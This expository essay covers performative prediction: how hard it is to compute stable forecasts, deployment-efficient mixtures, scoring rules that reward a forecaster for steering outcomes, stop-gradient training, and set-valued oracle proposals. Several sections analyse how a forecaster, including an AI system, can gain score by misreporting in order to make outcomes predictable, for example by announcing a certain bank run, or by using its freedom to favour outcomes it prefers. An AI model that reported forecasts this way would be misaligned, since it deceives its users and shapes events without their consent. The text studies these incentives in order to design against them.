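Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (January 2026) that a single stable model can be far harder to find than a mixture. This can be a reason to publish a mixture even when a single stable model exists.

The difficulty depends on a number ρ, which combines the strength of people's reactions with the shape of the loss. For squared loss, ρ is the most that average outcomes can move per unit change in the forecasts. In the polling examples, it was the steepness of r, which determined whether the firm's repeated corrections settled. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges whenever ρ is below 1, given a suitably smooth and curved loss.

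Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. This is true even for squared loss and outcomes that are linear functions of the forecasts. The hard cases involve many forecasts at once, each confined to a range such as 0 to 1, since repeatedly halving the range would solve the problem for a single forecast. They also proved, without relying on any conjecture about PPAD, that a method that learns about people's responses only by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

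The problem becomes hard abruptly as ρ rises above 1. For an accuracy of ε, there is an efficient algorithm if ρ exceeds 1 by no more than about ε⁴, but the problem is PPAD-hard if the excess is proportional to ε.

Mixtures avoid this barrier because they have to satisfy a weaker condition. A single stable model has to be right about the data that follow it, whereas each model in a mixture may be wrong about its own data, provided that no single alternative model does better on all the data combined.

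### Stabilising with few deployments

To build a mixture from a no-regret algorithm, an organisation has to deploy many models and observe how people respond to each. The number of deployments needed may be the main constraint. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year.

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (September 2026), Farina and Perdomo greatly reduced the number of models required. For a model with d adjustable parameters, their method finds an ε-stable mixture after about d × log(1/ε) deployments, ignoring smaller factors, while the earlier approach needs a number that grows like a power of 1/ε. They also prove that no method can do much better when ε is at most 1/d.

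The method starts with the whole range of possible models and deploys one near the middle. It uses the responses to estimate which direction would lower the loss, discards the part of the range in the other direction, and repeats. When little of the range is left, it computes weights for the deployed models so that no other model has an advantage of more than ε.

For the example with a jump at 1/2, this means repeatedly halving the range of possible forecasts. The organisation deploys 0.5, sees an outcome of 1 and discards all lower forecasts. It deploys 0.75, sees 0 and discards all higher ones. It then tries 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, reaching about 0.501 on its tenth forecast. An even mixture of 0.5 and that tenth forecast is stable to within 0.0005. Retraining on all past outcomes takes more than 5,000 rounds to get that close.

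The same paper gives a short proof that nearly stable mixtures exist. If the forecaster knew which rival model it would face, it could deploy that model and tie. A minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster can do almost as well without knowing the rival, by choosing a suitable mixture in advance. This requires a *convex* loss, meaning that the average of two models has a loss no greater than the average of their losses. Squared loss is convex. For one non-convex loss, Farina and Perdomo describe a response under which every mixture loses to some single model by at least 1/4.

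When reactions are weak and smooth, the forecaster doesn't need to randomise. Farina and Perdomo prove that if ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single model that is just as stable. When reactions jump, averaging can lose this stability. For example, the six forecasts in the retraining table average 0.628, but an organisation that always published 0.628 would always see an outcome of 0.

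## Choosing among several consistent forecasts, and getting one reported

Halving, randomising and retraining can all produce forecasts that are consistent or nearly so. But when several consistent forecasts exist, the theorems do not determine which one people will hear. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may also do better by reporting none of them.

### Equally accurate forecasts with different results

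Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a smooth version of the bank run. A newspaper publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and the true probability becomes

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so there are three consistent forecasts, as in the committee vote. All three are accurate, but a run is nine times as likely after a forecast of 0.9 as after a forecast of 0.1. A published forecast of 0.2 would be wrong, because the true probability would then be about 0.16, but it would leave depositors far better off than the accurate forecast of 0.9. The function r does not determine which of the three consistent forecasts the newspaper will print.

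Games with several equilibria have the same problem, and a shared reflective oracle solves it by stipulation, as it did for the two drivers. Sharing an oracle explains how the drivers can keep to the same side of the road without discussing it, but not why they share one, which is most of what needs explaining if they are strangers.

A shared procedure could replace the shared oracle. The search algorithm of Leike and colleagues always approaches the same table if it lists the questions and tries the candidate tables in a fixed order. Two drivers who relied on the same version would therefore agree, but a driver whose version used a different order might choose the other side of the road. The drivers would still need to agree on a version in advance, and it is simpler to have a traffic law.

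### Scoring a forecaster who has influence

A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what happens. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for reporting p when the event's true probability is q. The rule is *strictly proper* if S(q, q) is greater than S(p, q) whenever p differs from q, so that reporting the true probability is always the unique best choice. Squared error has this property, if a lower loss counts as a higher score. Its expected value is

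q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures the forecaster's error, and q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is. A forecaster who cannot affect q can reduce only the error, and does best by reporting q. But if q = r(p), the forecaster can also gain by choosing a p that makes the event less uncertain.

Suppose r(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, so that the only consistent forecast is 0.5. The expected loss is then 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is highest at the consistent forecast, where it is 0.25, and lowest at 0 and 1, where it is 0.20. A forecaster who announces 1 raises the true probability to 0.8. This makes the outcome more certain, which reduces the expected loss by more than the forecast's error of 0.2 adds to it.

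When the forecast has less influence on the outcome, the consistent forecast can have the lowest expected loss. If r(p) = 0.35 + 0.3p, the expected loss is 0.35 − 0.4p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.35 at 0 and 1. But this depends on the consistent forecast being exactly 0.5. If r(p) = 0.28 + 0.3p, the consistent forecast is 0.4, but the best report is 0.325, and the true probability is then 0.3775. Reporting 0.325 instead of 0.4 lowers the expected loss only from 0.24 to about 0.238, but the forecaster still has no reason to report 0.4.

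Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero shows what is happening. Any best report strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

p − r(p) = r′(p)(p − 0.5),

where r′(p) is the slope of r. The error is therefore zero only if p is 0.5 or if r is flat at p. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for all smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. If r is drawn at random from a sufficiently varied family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report.

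They also show that for every strictly proper rule, there is a response with a single consistent forecast p* where some other forecast gets a higher expected score. Their proof starts from r(p) = p, which makes every forecast consistent. Any strictly proper rule then gives some other forecast a higher expected score than p*. They tilt r around p* so that only p* remains consistent, but slightly enough that the other forecast still has the higher expected score.

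In the bank example, squared error rewards a false alarm that nearly comes true.

| Newspaper's forecast | True probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The best report is 1, so a newspaper that cared only about its score would announce that a run was certain. The announcement would cause a run with probability 0.946.

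### How far the best report can be from the truth

For squared error and a single event, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the slope of r never exceeds L in size, the best report is within L/2 of the true probability. If L is below 1, there is only one consistent forecast, and the best report is within L/(2(1 − L)) of that forecast. When r(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, these limits are 0.3 and 0.75, and the actual distances are 0.2 and 0.5.

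The limit on how far the best report can be from the consistent forecast becomes useless as L approaches 1. In an example from the paper's supplementary proofs, r starts at 0.024, rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, and then stays there. The only consistent forecast is 0.8, with an expected squared error of 0.16. Reporting 0 makes both the true probability and the expected squared error 0.024. The best report is therefore 0, which is close to the true probability it produces but as far below the consistent forecast as a report can be.

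A different scoring rule can reduce the error for yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules in which the penalty for a given error grows exponentially with the forecast. If r has a slope of at most 0.6, such a rule can keep the error below 0.01, but the penalty for a small misreport near 2/3 then has to be about 22,000 times the penalty for the same misreport near 1/2. They prove that penalties must vary exponentially under every rule with a similarly strong guarantee. An employer could hardly pay a person on such a scale, and a program trained on it might learn little about events with a probability near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given steepness.

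The errors were substantial in their simulations too. They generated 1,000 random linear responses for events with five possible outcomes, and calculated the best report under squared error for the 948 cases where the calculation finished within two minutes. The reported list of probabilities was, on average, a distance of 0.100 from the true list and 0.152 from the consistent one. These are toy responses, so we can't infer from them how large the errors would be for a real newspaper or polling firm.

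### Forecasters that ignore their own influence

Another approach keeps the ordinary scoring rule but changes what the forecaster optimises. The forecaster knows how people respond, but treats the event's current probability as fixed when improving the forecast. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe this as a game between two players. One chooses the forecast p to maximise the score S(p, q), taking q as given, and the other chooses the probability q to match r(p), taking p as given. If the rule is strictly proper, the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs in which p and q equal the same consistent forecast.

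A stop-gradient makes machine-learning software treat a quantity as constant when calculating a derivative. For squared error, the method moves p part of the way towards r(p) at each step. Suppose r(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p and the current forecast is 0.9. The true probability is then 0.74, so the forecaster lowers the forecast, and further steps bring it to 0.5. A forecaster that took its own influence into account would instead raise the forecast from 0.9 to 1.

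If there are several consistent forecasts, the starting point determines which one results. In the bank example, small steps from anywhere below 0.6 lead to 0.1, and small steps from anywhere above it lead to 0.9. Treutlein and Hudson consider this method safer than letting an AI system choose the forecast that best serves a goal of its own. But it doesn't protect the depositors, since the newspaper may start at 0.7 and end at 0.9.

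Some common training methods already ignore a forecast's influence on the outcome, because they adjust each forecast to fit an outcome that has already occurred. But a method that tries many forecasts and keeps those with the highest scores will learn to exploit that influence. Treutlein and Hudson warn that this can also happen indirectly. For example, if engineers try several training methods and keep the one with the lowest total loss, their selection favours methods that make outcomes easier to predict.

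A forecaster can also ignore its own influence and predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an AI system that ignores all effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety, but it is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody knows how to train one reliably. A forecast of this kind can also become inaccurate once published, like the polling firm's private estimate of 0.75.

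Dividing the influence among many forecasters has a similar effect to ignoring it. Treutlein and Hudson consider a prediction market whose public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports. If 100 equally weighted traders are scored by squared error and the slope of r is at most 0.6, each trader's equilibrium report is within 0.003 of the true probability, because no trader can move the public forecast by much. When several forecasts are consistent, the market may still settle on any of them.

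### Stability and optimality

The *performative risk* of a forecast is its expected loss on the outcomes that it brings about. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if no alternative has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no alternative has a lower expected loss on the outcomes that follow when the original forecast is used. When r(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the forecast 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

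Perdomo shows that the two conditions can conflict as sharply as possible. His example is again the response in which the event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0.01 below it for higher ones. The even mixture of 0.5 and a slightly higher number, which passes the continuous tests, is also nearly stable. But the event then has a probability close to 0.5, so the mixture's expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible under this response. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have an expected squared error of only 0.01.

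Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as match them, while Oesterheld and colleagues treat the same kind of steering as a failure of honesty. The disagreement depends partly on what the loss is for. Suppose 1% of students graduate after a forecast of 0 and 99% graduate after a forecast of 1. Both forecasts have the same performative risk under squared error, which rewards making students predictable regardless of whether they do well.

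A loss can instead score the outcome itself. Perdomo mentions one that falls as the outcome rises, which would favour the forecast of 1 here. This loss measures success at a policy goal rather than accuracy, so an agency that wants both accurate information and better outcomes has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Choosing by results or by robustness

The most direct way to choose among consistent forecasts is to publish the one with the best result. For the bank, this is 0.1. (Publishing 0 would reduce the chance of a run further, to 0.081, but the forecast would be wrong and readers might stop trusting the newspaper.) The rule works well when everyone agrees on what is best. But if a bandwagon effect made both 0.2 and 0.8 consistent forecasts of candidate A's chance of winning, a polling firm following this rule would be helping to choose the winner.

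A more neutral rule is to publish a stable forecast, meaning one that repeated correction returns to after a small error. This excludes 0.6, because correcting a small error there moves the forecast further away, but it doesn't settle the choice between 0.1 and 0.9, which matters most to depositors.

One could break the tie by choosing the consistent forecast that moves least when r is slightly wrong. If the true probability were 0.01 higher after every forecast, the consistent forecast of 0.1 would move to about 0.118, and that of 0.9 to about 0.925. The newspaper would then choose 0.1, but only because of the shape of r. With a slightly different r, the same rule would lead it to announce that a run is probable.

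### A theorem that selects a solution

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) argues that giving a capable AI system any freedom to choose among consistent answers is dangerous, because the system could use it to favour outcomes it prefers. He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule fixed in advance.

The rule relies on the *Knaster–Tarski theorem*, which uses order instead of continuity. For sets of probabilities, the theorem concerns a map F that turns each set into another set. F must be *isotone*, meaning that if C is contained in D, then F(C) is contained in F(D). The theorem states that F has a *least fixed point*, a set M with F(M) = M that is contained in every other fixed point. The proof is short:

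1. Consider every set C for which F(C) is contained in C. There is at least one, the set of all numbers from 0 to 1. Let M be the intersection of all these sets.
2. M is contained in each such C, so F(M) is contained in F(C), and therefore in C. Since this holds for every such C, F(M) is contained in M.
3. Applying F again shows that F(F(M)) is contained in F(M). So F(M) is one of the sets in step 1, and M is contained in it. Therefore F(M) = M.
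4. Every fixed point of F is also one of the sets in step 1, so it contains M.

The same argument works in any *complete lattice*, an ordered collection in which every subset has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) applies fixed-point theorems to sets of probabilities that a learning program repeatedly updates.

The theorem also applies directly to numbers. If r never falls, there is a lowest consistent forecast, even if r jumps upward. If depositors run at any forecast of at least 0.3, the lowest consistent forecast is 0. But always publishing the lowest consistent forecast is arbitrary, because forecasting survival instead of failure would reverse the choice. The theorem also does not apply to the flood example, where r falls. Ordering sets by inclusion avoids both problems.

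### Reporting a set

Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the forecaster announces the set C. The *baseline*, f(∅), is the probability if the forecaster gives no answer. Requiring only that f(C) belong to C is not enough. For the bank, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this condition and don't overlap, so there is no smallest solution. The condition also doesn't account for readers who narrow the set down and act on only part of it.

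Heitzig therefore defines F(C) as the set of values f(C′) for all subsets C′ of C, including C itself and the empty set, and calls C *strongly self-consistent* if F(C) = C. Adding elements to C only adds subsets, so F is isotone whatever the response f. The Knaster–Tarski theorem then provides a least strongly self-consistent set, which the forecaster reports.

Suppose the town in the flood example does nothing if it receives no forecast, and puts up its barriers if any announced number is above 0.6. As before, the chance of a flood is 0.8 without barriers and 0.3 with them. Starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly gives the answer:

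1. The empty set has only itself as a subset, and the response is 0.8. The next set is {0.8}.
2. The subsets of {0.8} are the empty set, which leads to 0.8, and {0.8} itself, which leads to 0.3. The next set is {0.3, 0.8}.
3. The empty set and {0.3} lead to 0.8, while {0.8} and {0.3, 0.8} lead to 0.3. The set no longer changes.

The agency announces that the chance of a flood is in the set {0.3, 0.8}. It does not have to choose between the two values. It also does not have to draw lots or find the right odds, as it would when mixing at the threshold. If people did not react to forecasts, the set would contain only the true probability. Campbell-Moore treats a self-referential sentence in much the same way, using a set of credences that contains only 0 and 1.

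A forecast of "0.3 or 0.8" is less precise than a single number, so a resident buying insurance learns much less from it than from a correct forecast of 0.6. The agency knows that the town will respond to the announcement by putting up its barriers, which will make the chance 0.3. But it cannot publish 0.3 alone, because the town would then leave the barriers in storage.

### How the baseline affects the answer

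Heitzig illustrates the loss of precision with a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Without a forecast, the probability would be 0.4. Her investors would react to a forecast, and the consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If the forecaster may report only intervals, and people react to an interval no more extremely than to the individual probabilities in it, the answer is the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Starting at 0.4 and repeatedly correcting the forecast for the investors' reaction would lead to 0.1.

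The baseline therefore affects the selection, much as the starting point does for a forecaster that ignores its own influence. With a baseline of 0.85, the interval would run from 0.85 to 0.9. Heitzig defends leaving out the other consistent forecasts by arguing that someone who starts from the baseline would not reach them. The founder might reply that an announcement of 0.9 would have been just as accurate and would have saved her company.

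If ambiguity itself pulls the startup's chances towards 0.4, as in Heitzig's own calculation, and the answer need not be an interval, the least solution consists of the numbers from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some scattered points above them. He also offers an "even-handed" variant, which must include the baseline and every consistent single forecast. For the startup, this gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, which favours none of the three forecasts but excludes only a fifth of the possible probabilities. Once this answer is reported, the startup succeeds with probability 0.41. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so someone still has to choose, but they can do so once, in public, before any question is asked.

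The proposal also requires more knowledge than an ordinary forecast. If probabilities are rounded to two decimal places, there are 101 possible forecasts but 2¹⁰¹ possible sets of forecasts. Allowing only intervals reduces the number of sets to 5,151, plus the empty set. Even then, the forecaster has to estimate how people would respond to announcements that nobody will make, while outcomes show only how people responded to the one that was made.

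Scoring rules for sets are difficult to design, so Heitzig splits the work between two programs. One predicts the single probability that would follow each possible announcement, and an ordinary strictly proper rule scores its prediction for the announcement actually made. The other searches for the least fixed point and publishes it. The predictor then has no incentive to steer the outcome, provided its training ignores how its predictions affect which set the search selects.
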